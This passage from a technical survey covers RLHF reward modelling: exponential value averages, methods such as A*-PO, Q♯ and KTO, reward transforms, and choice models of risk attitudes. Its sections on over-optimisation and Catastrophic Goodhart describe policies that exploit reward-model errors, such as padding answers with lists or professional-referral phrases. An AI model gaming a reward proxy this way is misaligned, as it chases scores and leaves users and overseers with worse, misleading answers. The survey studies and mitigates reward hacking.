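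The main experiments used β = 1/2 to estimate V but β = 0.001 to train the policy. The exact argument requires the same β in both stages. With different values, the probabilities that would make every error zero don't add up to one, so no policy can satisfy all the targets. The method still makes sense as ordinary reinforcement learning, because each step makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds V by more than a small correction for the KL penalty. The results are therefore better evidence for V as a benchmark than for the exact formula.

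The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 7,500 competition problems. GRPO and REBEL are reinforcement learning algorithms that have the policy write at least two answers per problem during training.

| Method | Training time | Accuracy on MATH500 | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 62.8% | – |
| PPO | 20.5 hours | 74.4% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 20.2 hours | 73.2% | 0.172 |
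| REBEL | 14.7 hours | 74.6% | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 hours | 76.2% | 0.078 |

A*-PO solved eight more of the 500 test problems than REBEL, and with smaller models the four methods were about equally accurate. The evidence that A*-PO saves time is more convincing. In a separate experiment with much longer answers, it took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, and its average accuracy was about the same as PPO's.

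Eight samples are enough here partly because no reward can exceed 1. With a learned reward, a rare answer can dominate the exponential average. In the poem example with β = 0.5, the excellent poem accounts for 97% of Z, but eight samples have a 92% chance of missing it. All eight poems are dull 43% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 instead of the true value of 2.71. Brantley and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the reference policy has some minimum chance of solving each problem. In practice, leaving out problems for which all eight answers were wrong cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy.

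### Choosing one token at a time

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the exponential average to each token instead of to complete answers. The method leaves the reference policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller model. For each possible next token, the smaller model predicts the distribution of the final reward R if the reference policy wrote the rest of the answer. Q♯ then multiplies the token's probability by the average of e^(R/β) over that distribution.

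One of their examples shows why an ordinary average would be wrong. The reference policy first goes left or right. Going left always leads to a reward of 0.1. After going right, the reference policy chooses a path with a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and a path with a reward of 0 in the other 95%. The average reward is thus 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. An earlier method, controlled decoding (CD), uses these averages and favours the left. But a policy that goes right can choose the path to 1 every time. With β = 0.1, the value of going right is

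0.1 × log(0.05 × e^10 + 0.95) = 0.70,

so the optimal policy nearly always goes right. It switches to favouring the left only when β exceeds about 0.73, because making the 5% path more likely then costs too much.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The reference policies were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and the predictor had 1 billion.

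| Test and reference policy | Accuracy without guidance | CD | Q♯ | KL with CD | KL with Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was slightly more accurate in every case and stayed much closer to the reference policy. The methods also differ in how they collect data and fit their predictions, so the exponential average may not explain the whole difference. The small predictor also raised the accuracy of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH.

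The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, not from comparisons. In *PITA*, Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) tested Q♯ with a reward model fitted to comparisons. This version reached 67.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 78.4% for Q♯ with true rewards and 69.1% for the reference policy alone. They attribute the poor result to inconsistent reward estimates. Exponential weighting would make such errors more harmful. With β = 0.1, overestimating an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies its weight by e^5, or about 148.

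PITA avoids the separate reward model by comparing every answer with one fixed answer, which the reference policy produces by always taking the most likely token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's reward exceeds the fixed answer's by the log-odds of being preferred to it. Those odds, raised to the power 1/β, can therefore replace e^(r/β) in the exponential average, which becomes the average odds when β = 1.

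As a shortcut, the working version of PITA predicts the average chance of winning and converts that into log-odds, which can be very different from the logarithm of the average odds. If half of the possible continuations win 90% of the time and the other half win 10% of the time, the average chance is 50%, which gives log-odds of 0. The average odds are 4.56, whose logarithm is 1.52. PITA still reached 77.1% on GSM8K, but its KL divergence was 6.15, more than twice that of Q♯. A language model supplied its comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would do with human judgements.

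### When chance makes the choice

A*-PO and Q♯ benefit from a convenient property of text. Once a chatbot has chosen a token, the next state is certain, because it is just the old text with the token added. Zhou and colleagues show how this simplifies the problem. In general, two equations define the value V(s) of a state and the value Q(s, t) of choosing t in that state:

V(s) = β log E[e^(Q(s, t)/β)], averaging over the reference policy's choices,

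Q(s, t) = immediate reward + E[V(next state)], averaging over what the environment might do.

If each action can lead to only one next state, the second average, over next states, disappears. Substituting one equation into the other repeatedly then leaves a single exponential average over complete answers. If the environment is random, the second average remains, and the calculation alternates between exponential and ordinary averages.

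In a random environment, using a single exponential average over both the agent's choices and chance outcomes makes the agent overvalue actions that pay off only by luck. Suppose that, in the example with two branches, chance decides what happens after going right, so the agent gets 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, whatever it does. Going right is then worth 0.05 and going left is worth 0.1. If the reference policy goes each way half the time, the correct policy at β = 0.1 goes left 62% of the time. A single exponential average still gives 0.70 for going right, so an agent using it would go right 99.8% of the time.

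Large losses hardly change this. If the agent lost 10 in the unlucky 95% of cases, going right would be worth −9.45 on average, but the exponential average would fall only from 0.7005 to 0.7004.

Levine traces the mistake to control as inference, which treats the choice of actions as a probability problem. It assumes a signal that reports success at each step, with a probability proportional to e^(reward). One then infers which actions the agent most likely took, given that every step succeeded. This gives the right policy in a predictable environment, but in a random one success is also evidence that the agent was lucky, so the calculation overestimates the probability of favourable events. According to Levine, this amounts to assuming that the agent can change the environment's probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. His correction keeps those probabilities fixed and lets only the policy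 change, which restores the ordinary average over what the environment might do.

Bhole and colleagues make the distinction explicit by giving the policy and the environment separate KL penalties. Equal coefficients produce the lucky agent's formula, which is easy to estimate because it needs only samples from the reference policy. An infinite penalty on changing the environment gives Levine's correction. Reversing the sign of the environment's penalty makes the agent plan for bad luck. When the environment is deterministic, nothing about it can change, so all these versions agree.

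A single answer to a prompt is deterministic in this sense, but a long conversation isn't, because the chatbot doesn't choose the user's replies. The same is true of an agent that searches the web or runs a program with unpredictable results. If a developer sampled whole conversations and averaged e^(R/β) over them, a reply that usually annoyed users but occasionally delighted one could get a high value. To avoid this, the developer would have to use the exponential average for the chatbot's own words and an ordinary average for the users' replies. Similarly, if the same answer gets different scores, the developer should average them before applying the exponential, or answers with erratic scores will look better than they are.

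## Should the fitted reward be transformed before it is optimised?

Comparisons provide little information about the size of a large gap in reward. When a gap grows from 6 to 10, the logistic loss falls by only 0.002, but with β = 1 the optimal policy's odds of writing the better answer become 55 times higher. Training therefore responds strongly to differences in reward that the data barely constrain. One remedy is to compress large gaps before training the policy, at the risk of compressing real differences in quality too.

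### Over-optimisation

If training pushes a policy too far towards an imperfect reward, its answers eventually get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They fitted other reward models to its choices and trained policies on those. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the curve

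gold reward = d × (A − B log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. A and B depend on the size of the fitted reward model and the amount of data. The curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. If the formula holds that far out, a policy with about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the best one has lost its whole improvement.

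Adding a KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at a given divergence. Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to their win rates, and its error is half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when the reward comes from M comparisons. In their theory, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average gain over the reference policy is then at most

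s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n). The useful KL divergence therefore grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of it.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each fitted reward model, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the peak gold score. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, where M is the number of comparisons, while log M explained 99.0% and M itself 57.1%. For this model, the evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for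 a square root. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiment involved no human judges, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### When the KL penalty fails

The limit that depends on K comes from the exponential average. No policy can raise the penalised objective above β log E[e^(r/β)], so a policy with divergence K has an average reward of at most

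βK + β log E[e^(r/β)]

for every positive β. If the reference policy's rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the second term is s²/(2β). Choosing the β that gives the lowest limit leaves s√(2K), which shrinks to zero with K. A policy close to the reference policy therefore cannot earn a much higher reward.

This guarantee disappears if E[e^(r/β)] is infinite for every β. That happens when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the fitted reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the errors give the reward a heavy tail and true quality has a light one, some policies have an arbitrarily high fitted reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it.

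In their proof, the new policy produces rewards above some high level t with probability c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t)/P(r > t)).

Suppose the reference policy exceeds a reward of x with probability 1/x³, and a new policy gives probability c/t to answers with reward above t, where c = 10. At t = 1,000, the average reward rises by about 15 for a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it rises by the same amount for a divergence of 0.0003. If the tail instead falls as e^(−x), the average reward rises by about 10 and the divergence is about 10 at both values of t, so aiming for rarer answers does not reduce the divergence.

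Training won't necessarily find these policies. But with a heavy tail the penalised objective has no highest value, whatever β a developer chooses.

A light tail is not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can rise without limit as β shrinks if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and if quality itself has no upper limit. They also give an example without independence. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is exact except for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Selecting for ever higher rewards then mostly finds middling answers with large errors. (They say that average quality tends to 0. In fact it tends to 1, because the better middling answers pass more often, but it still stops rising.)

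Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, but the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards and found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add 13.35 units of KL divergence. The results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Since over-optimisation occurs anyway, they suspect that errors and quality are not independent.

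### Diminishing returns: the log-sigmoid

A transform replaces the reward r with u(r), where u is an increasing function. It keeps the order of the answers but changes the gaps between them, as a utility function does with sums of money. If u has an upper limit, E[e^(u/β)] is finite, which rules out the catastrophic case. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounding and reshaping rewards among the defences against policies that exploit errors in the reward.

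Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform from a definition of success:

1. Call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward.
2. Aim for a policy that writes each answer with probability proportional to p(y) × P(good)^(1/β), where p is the reference policy. With β = 1, this is what the reference policy would write given that the answer is good.
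3. Training with a KL penalty gives probabilities proportional to p(y) × e^(u/β). The two match if u = log P(good), so

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01.

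The ratio −u″/u′ measures how risk-averse a utility function is at a given point. It equals the constant a for exponential utility and σ(r − r_ref) for the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid is therefore nearly linear far below the reference answer's reward and close to an exponential utility with a = 1 far above it. The transform changes only how much additional KL divergence a further increase in reward justifies. It does not make training risk-averse, because each answer's fitted reward is a fixed number.

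The transform also makes the sum of several rewards meaningful. A sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of a product, so if judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good in each respect, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both answers, but the transformed sum is higher for the first, which has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, compared with 45% for the second.

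Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Two automatic judges rated the policies trained on the transformed reward higher at every level of KL divergence. These policies also used fewer tricks that raised the reward models' scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

The choice of r_ref was essential. For harmlessness, it came from variations of "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt. Setting r_ref to zero for every prompt gave worse results than using no transform, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a separate constant for each prompt. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts.

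### Optimising the chance of winning

The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can still have a very large negative value. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the plain sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference answers. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats a reference answer. For a single reference answer, the sigmoid's −u″/u′ is 2σ(r − r_ref) − 1, which is negative below the reference and positive above it.

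They used PPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters and compared it with its starting version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. An automatic judge chose the winners, with a correction for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
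| Rescaled to lie between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid, although it does not flatten high rewards. Both methods shrink the reward to a range of about 1 while the KL coefficient stays at 0.005, which makes the KL penalty heavier relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of ordinary training. Much of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from its scale rather than its shape.

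The table also compares policies at the end of training, after the worst ones had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version reached during training. Its main benefit is that training can stop at a wider range of times without ruining the policy. They attribute this partly to the sigmoid's effect on PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are extreme. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic, and less evident on Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse even without the transform.

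Azar and colleagues had already proposed a general framework for such choices in 2023, called ΨPO. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes it, training maximises

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

Here the policy generates y, a fixed policy generates the opposing answer y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts the probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, which gives ordinary RLHF. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the probability unchanged, so training maximises the chance that y is preferred to y′. Unlike applying a sigmoid to a fitted reward, IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model.

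IPO can train directly on comparisons, as DPO does. Its loss, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also analyses, is

(log(π(chosen)/p(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/p(rejected)) − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss gives training a finite target even when all judges agree. If a share q of judges prefers A to B, the best fit raises the log-odds of A by (2q − 1)/(2β), compared with log(q/(1 − q))/β under DPO. At β = 0.1, a 75% preference multiplies the odds by 12 under IPO and by 59,049 under DPO. A unanimous preference multiplies them by 148 under IPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in a small artificial experiment where IPO did not.

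IPO's finite target can be too small. At β = 1, the target is 0.5. If the reference policy is twice as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, a policy with zero loss still writes the rejected answer more often. IPO also controls only the ratio between answers in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that probability can move to a third answer that no comparison covers, and the KL divergence can then grow without limit. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO similarly needs data with wide coverage.

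### KTO and the value function from prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, puts the transform inside the training loss. It needs only single answers labelled good or bad. The method uses the reward implied by the policy, R = log(π(y)/p(y)), and training tries to increase the value

λ_D × σ(β(R − z₀)) for a good answer,

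λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − R)) for a bad answer.

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the two λs are weights. In KTO, β controls how quickly the value levels off.

The S-shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their formula, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the powers with a sigmoid because the powers made training numerically unstable. They did not keep the heavier weight on losses as a default. In their tests, training generally worked best when good examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones.

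In automatic evaluations, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one model trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on school mathematics was 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Replacing the sigmoid in KTO's loss with a log-sigmoid reduced accuracy to 42.5%, and replacing it with a straight line reduced it to 42.0%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the straight line reduced accuracy from 52.6% to 6.1%. These results show that the shape of the loss affects accuracy, but they cannot show whether the sigmoid works better because it matches how people feel losses and gains.

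Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation, which is that a sigmoid is flat at both ends, so examples with extreme implied rewards hardly affect training. These can include mislabelled examples, which DPO weights heavily. KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it could therefore underfit complicated preferences.

### What a transform discards

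The table shows each transform applied to the same five rewards, measured from the reference. The sigmoid column is also the probability that IPO optimises, if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is a single opposing answer. For the KTO column, each of these numbers is the implied reward of a good answer minus z₀, with β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1.

| Reward minus reference | Unchanged | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | KTO value |
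|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2.127 | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |

With raw rewards and β = 1, raising an answer's reward from −2 to 2 multiplies its odds by 55, and so does raising it from 6 to 10. Under the log-sigmoid, the first increase multiplies the odds by 7.4 and the second by only 1.002. A larger β would shrink the effect of both increases equally, including the one near the reference, which comparisons measure well.

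But a large reward can still be well measured. Suppose judges prefer C to D, B to C and A to B, each 95% of the time. Each gap in reward is 2.94, so B is 5.89 above D and A is 8.83 above it. If D is the reference answer, the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds of A over B by only 1.003, compared with 19 for raw rewards, so it nearly removes a gap that 95% of judgements support. If B is the reference answer, the factor is 1.9.

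A high reference therefore preserves more of the differences between good answers, which is a reason to prefer the 85th percentile to a typical answer. A fixed reference still becomes too low as the policy improves. Fu and colleagues do not settle how quickly a transformed reward should level off. The right speed probably depends on how high the reward can get before the comparisons stop being informative.

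The case for a transform is weakest when the reward measures the goal itself. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns have heavy tails, so a heavy-tailed reward is correct here. If a developer clips profits and losses to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at the limit to a much larger one.

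## Do comparisons reveal how people weigh gambles?

Compressing the gaps between rewards does harm only if the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, and those sizes matter most when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that maximises average reward prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 4. The people whose choices produced those rewards might not take that bet, and we can't learn whether they would from their choices between sure outcomes. We also need their choices between gambles, and what we learn from those depends on how the model combines chance outcomes with noisy judgement.

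### Choices between sure outcomes

Suppose judges pick poem A over poem B 90% of the time, and B over poem C 75% of the time. We then offer them either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If they value a gamble at its average reward, it matches a sure B when

p = (r_B − r_C)/(r_A − r_C).

We can calculate the rewards from the percentages only if we assume a shape for the noise. The table compares logistic, normal and Cauchy noise, the last of which has much heavier tails.

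| Assumed noise | Gap from C to B | Gap from B to A | Matching probability p | Predicted choices of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 96.4% |
| Normal | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.34 | 97.5% |
| Cauchy | 1.00 | 3.08 | 0.25 | 92.3% |

The judges' choices are the same in every row, so the differences in p come entirely from the assumption about noise.

Comparing A with C directly would help to identify the noise, but even knowing the right curve wouldn't determine p. Suppose the logistic model holds exactly, with rewards of 0 for C, 1.10 for B and 3.30 for A, and judges apply exponential utility to these rewards when they face a gamble. A risk-neutral judge would give up a sure B for a 33% chance of A, with C otherwise. A judge with a = 1 needs a 69% chance of A, and a judge with a = −1 needs 8%. All three have the same choice probabilities when they compare the poems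 themselves.

Choice frequencies measure how reliably people tell two outcomes apart, not what chances they will take to get one rather than the other, which is what von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures. If people choose $101 over $100 99% of the time, and $200 over $101 99% of the time, with the rest due to slips, a logistic choice model fits the same reward gap to both pairs. Treating those rewards as utilities would make a sure $101 exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or $200, but nearly everyone would take the gamble.

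Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of reward gaps through how often people choose each option. To predict choices between gambles from those gaps, we must also assume that people rank gambles by average reward.

### Extending the Bradley-Terry model to gambles

Several extensions of the Bradley-Terry model agree with it perfectly on sure outcomes and disagree about gambles. Take a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance, against a sure reward of 1:

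- Averaging the rewards makes the gamble worth 2, so judges pick it with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%.
- Averaging the strengths e^r gives the gamble a strength of (1 + e⁴)/2, or 27.8, against 2.7 for the sure reward. Judges then pick the gamble 27.8/(27.8 + 2.7), or 91%, of the time.
- Averaging the choice probabilities starts from how often judges would pick each outcome over the sure reward, which is 27% for 0 and 95% for 4. The average is 61%.

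The gap between these rules grows when the prize is large and rare.

| Gamble | Sure reward | Averaging rewards | Averaging strengths | Averaging choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4, equal chance | 1 | 73% | 91% | 61% |
| 0 or 4, equal chance | 3 | 27% | 58% | 39% |
| 10 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 | 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 34% |

Averaging strengths is equivalent to using a risk-seeking exponential utility. The gamble's average strength is 27.8, and the logarithm of that is 3.33, the gamble's entropic certainty equivalent at a = −1. Judges therefore treat the gamble like a sure reward of 3.33. Anyone who extends Zermelo's formula p_i/(p_i + p_j) to gambles by averaging strengths assumes that judges seek risk, perhaps without noticing.

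Averaging choice probabilities describes judges who see how the gamble turned out before they compare, as people usually do when they watch finished clips. In the earlier choice between a gamble of 9 or −10 and a safe 0, judges who sum rewards go by the outcome, so they pick the gamble about half the time. They would still pick it about half the time if the prize rose from 9 to 900. Judges who knew the odds but not the outcome, and averaged the rewards, would almost always pick the gamble if the prize were 900.

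We could also treat the attitude to risk as an unknown and let the data decide. The model is then

P(gamble chosen) = σ(λ × (certainty equivalent of the gamble − sure reward)),

where the certainty equivalent is the entropic one and depends on a. With λ = 1, setting a to 0 gives the rule that averages rewards, and setting it to −1 gives the rule that averages strengths. If judges picked the gamble of 0 or 4 only half the time against a sure 1, a would be about 0.61. No single a reproduces the rule that averages choice probabilities. Its 61% against a sure 1 implies a = 0.29, while its 39% against a sure 3 implies a = −0.29.

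In this model, choices between sure outcomes determine the rewards, up to the unknown constant and scale, and choices that involve gambles determine a.

### When the more cautious judge looks bolder

Economists have estimated attitudes to risk from noisy choices for decades, usually with the noise added to utilities instead of certainty equivalents. The chance of picking a gamble is then

σ(λ × (average utility of the gamble − utility of the sure amount)).

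*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) points out that this can make cautious people look bold. It gives the example of choosing between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The gamble averages $6.90, so a risk-neutral judge prefers it, but under exponential utility anyone with a risk-aversion coefficient *a* above about 0.015 prefers the $5. The table assumes λ = 1.

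| Risk aversion a | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Chance of picking it, noise on utilities | Chance of picking it, noise on certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.05 | $2.99 | 16% | 12% |
| 0.11 | $1.96 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5 | $1.21 | 28% | 2.2% |
| 1 | $1.11 | 42% | 2.0% |

With noise on utilities, the judge with a = 1 picks the gamble almost four times as often as the judge with a = 0.11, despite valuing it at barely more than its worst outcome. This happens because exponential utility is flat at high a. When a = 1, the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 are 0.63, 0.99 and 1.00, so the difference between $1 and $60 is only 0.37. The noise is as large as before, which is large compared with that difference. As a grows further, all utilities shrink towards zero and every choice approaches a coin flip.

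Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this also happens beyond the logistic curve and their example. Here, one gamble is riskier than another if people with low risk aversion prefer it and people with high risk aversion don't. For every such pair, and for independent noise of any shape, the chance of picking the riskier gamble rises as risk aversion increases beyond some level.

This makes estimates of a ambiguous, since a judge who takes the $60 gamble 28% of the time could have an a of 0.03 or 0.5. It also puts a ceiling on the estimates. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of taking the gamble never falls below 11%, so no value of a fits a judge who takes it 5% of the time. Larger stakes lower the ceiling, because multiplying every payoff by 100 moves the turning point from 0.11 to 0.0011.

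They fix this by putting the noise in *a* itself. For each choice, the model draws a random value of *a* around the judge's usual level, and the judge picks the gamble if that value is below 0.015. Raising the usual level then always makes the judge less likely to pick the gamble. This *random parameter model* implies that people never pick an option that is worse at every level of *a*. People sometimes do, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a small chance of a mistake, much as Christiano and colleagues did for careless answers.

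They fitted both models to 7,928 choices between gambles that 253 Danish adults had made in an earlier experiment. They used a utility function with constant relative risk aversion because the payoffs were too large for exponential utility. With this function, doubling the stakes doubles a gamble's certainty equivalent, and a coefficient of 0 means risk neutrality.

| Participants | Coefficient with noise on utilities | Coefficient with noise on risk aversion |
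|---|---|---|
| All | 0.661 | 0.752 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.031 | 1.231 |
| Most risk-averse 20% | 1.465 | 1.869 |

As the theory predicts, the difference between the models widens from 14% to 28% as risk aversion rises. But the participants' true coefficients are unknown, so the results don't show which model is right.

The size of the noise is a large part of the problem. The model with noise on utilities needed a choice precision of about 129 to fit the most risk-averse 20%, compared with 0.28 for the whole sample. With the precision held at 0.28, the model's estimate of this group's risk aversion dropped from 1.465 to 0.712, which would make them hardly more cautious than everyone else.

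### The case for certainty equivalents

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept this criticism of adding noise to utilities but think that Apesteguia and Ballester's standard also rules out some good models. Using the same Danish data, they find that the usual model's estimates mostly agree with those of competing models once the amount of noise is allowed to differ from person to person.

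They mainly defend models that add noise to certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is in dollars however cautious the judge is, so the noise doesn't grow relative to it. By contrast, in models that add noise to utility, multiplying a judge's exponential utility by e^(5a) leaves every preference between gambles unchanged, but at a = 1 it reduces the chance of picking the $60 gamble from 42% to practically zero.

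Adding noise to certainty equivalents still fails Apesteguia and Ballester's test for some pairs of gambles. Suppose gamble Y pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, while gamble X pays 0 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, and 15 with probability 1/4. X is Y with a coin flip that adds 5 to the good outcome or subtracts 5 from it, so every risk-averse judge prefers Y.

| Risk aversion a | Certainty equivalent of Y | Certainty equivalent of X | Chance of picking Y |
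|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 3.28 | 2.93 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 50.1% |

A judge with a = 1 cares about little except the worst outcome, which is 0 in both gambles. Keffert and Schweizer argue that such a judge really is nearly indifferent, so a choice near 50-50 is reasonable, and that the mistake is using this pair to measure risk aversion.

They therefore propose a weaker standard. They measure the strength of a preference by the sure amount that, added to every outcome of the worse gamble, would make it as good as the better one. A model has to pass only on pairs where this amount moves steadily in favour of the safer option as risk aversion rises. These include every choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and most of the pairs experimenters use.

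Under exponential utility, adding a constant to a gamble adds the same constant to its certainty equivalent, so the sure amount is exactly the difference in certainty equivalents. The model with noise on certainty equivalents therefore meets the weaker standard. Keffert and Schweizer show that exponential utility is essentially the only kind of utility for which the model meets it. With constant relative risk aversion, the same model fails badly even on some standard experimental gambles.

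This is a good reason to fit judges' attitudes to risk with the formula based on certainty equivalents, which also reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when there is no gamble. Adding the noise to utilities instead would make the fitted reward a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and so would assume that how often judges choose each option reveals their attitudes to risk.

### Reversals that no noise can remove

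Sung and Wincelberg (2026) are more critical of exponential utility in *Risk Aversion Reversals*. They count one gamble as riskier than another only if it is the other gamble plus extra uncertainty that averages zero. X is riskier than Y in this sense. A reversal occurs when the more risk-averse of two people picks the safer gamble less often than the other person does.

A very careless person could produce a reversal for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. Sung and Wincelberg therefore look for reversals that occur whatever the noise. They let the two people have different amounts and shapes of noise, and let the noise vary from one pair of gambles to another, provided that similar pairs have similar noise. Let u_A be the utility of the more risk-averse person and u_B the utility of the other. Their theorem is that reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio of second derivatives,

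u_B″(x)/u_A″(x),

has no upper limit. If the two people have exponential utility with risk aversions a and b, where a is larger, the ratio is (b/a) e^((a−b)x), which grows forever as x rises.

When the noise is on utilities, we can see how this happens by adding the same amount to every outcome in a choice between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 0 or 10.

| Amount added | a = 0.2, λ = 1: picks the sure option | a = 0.2, λ = 3: picks the sure option | a = 0.1, λ = 1: picks the sure option |
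|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 95.2% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% |

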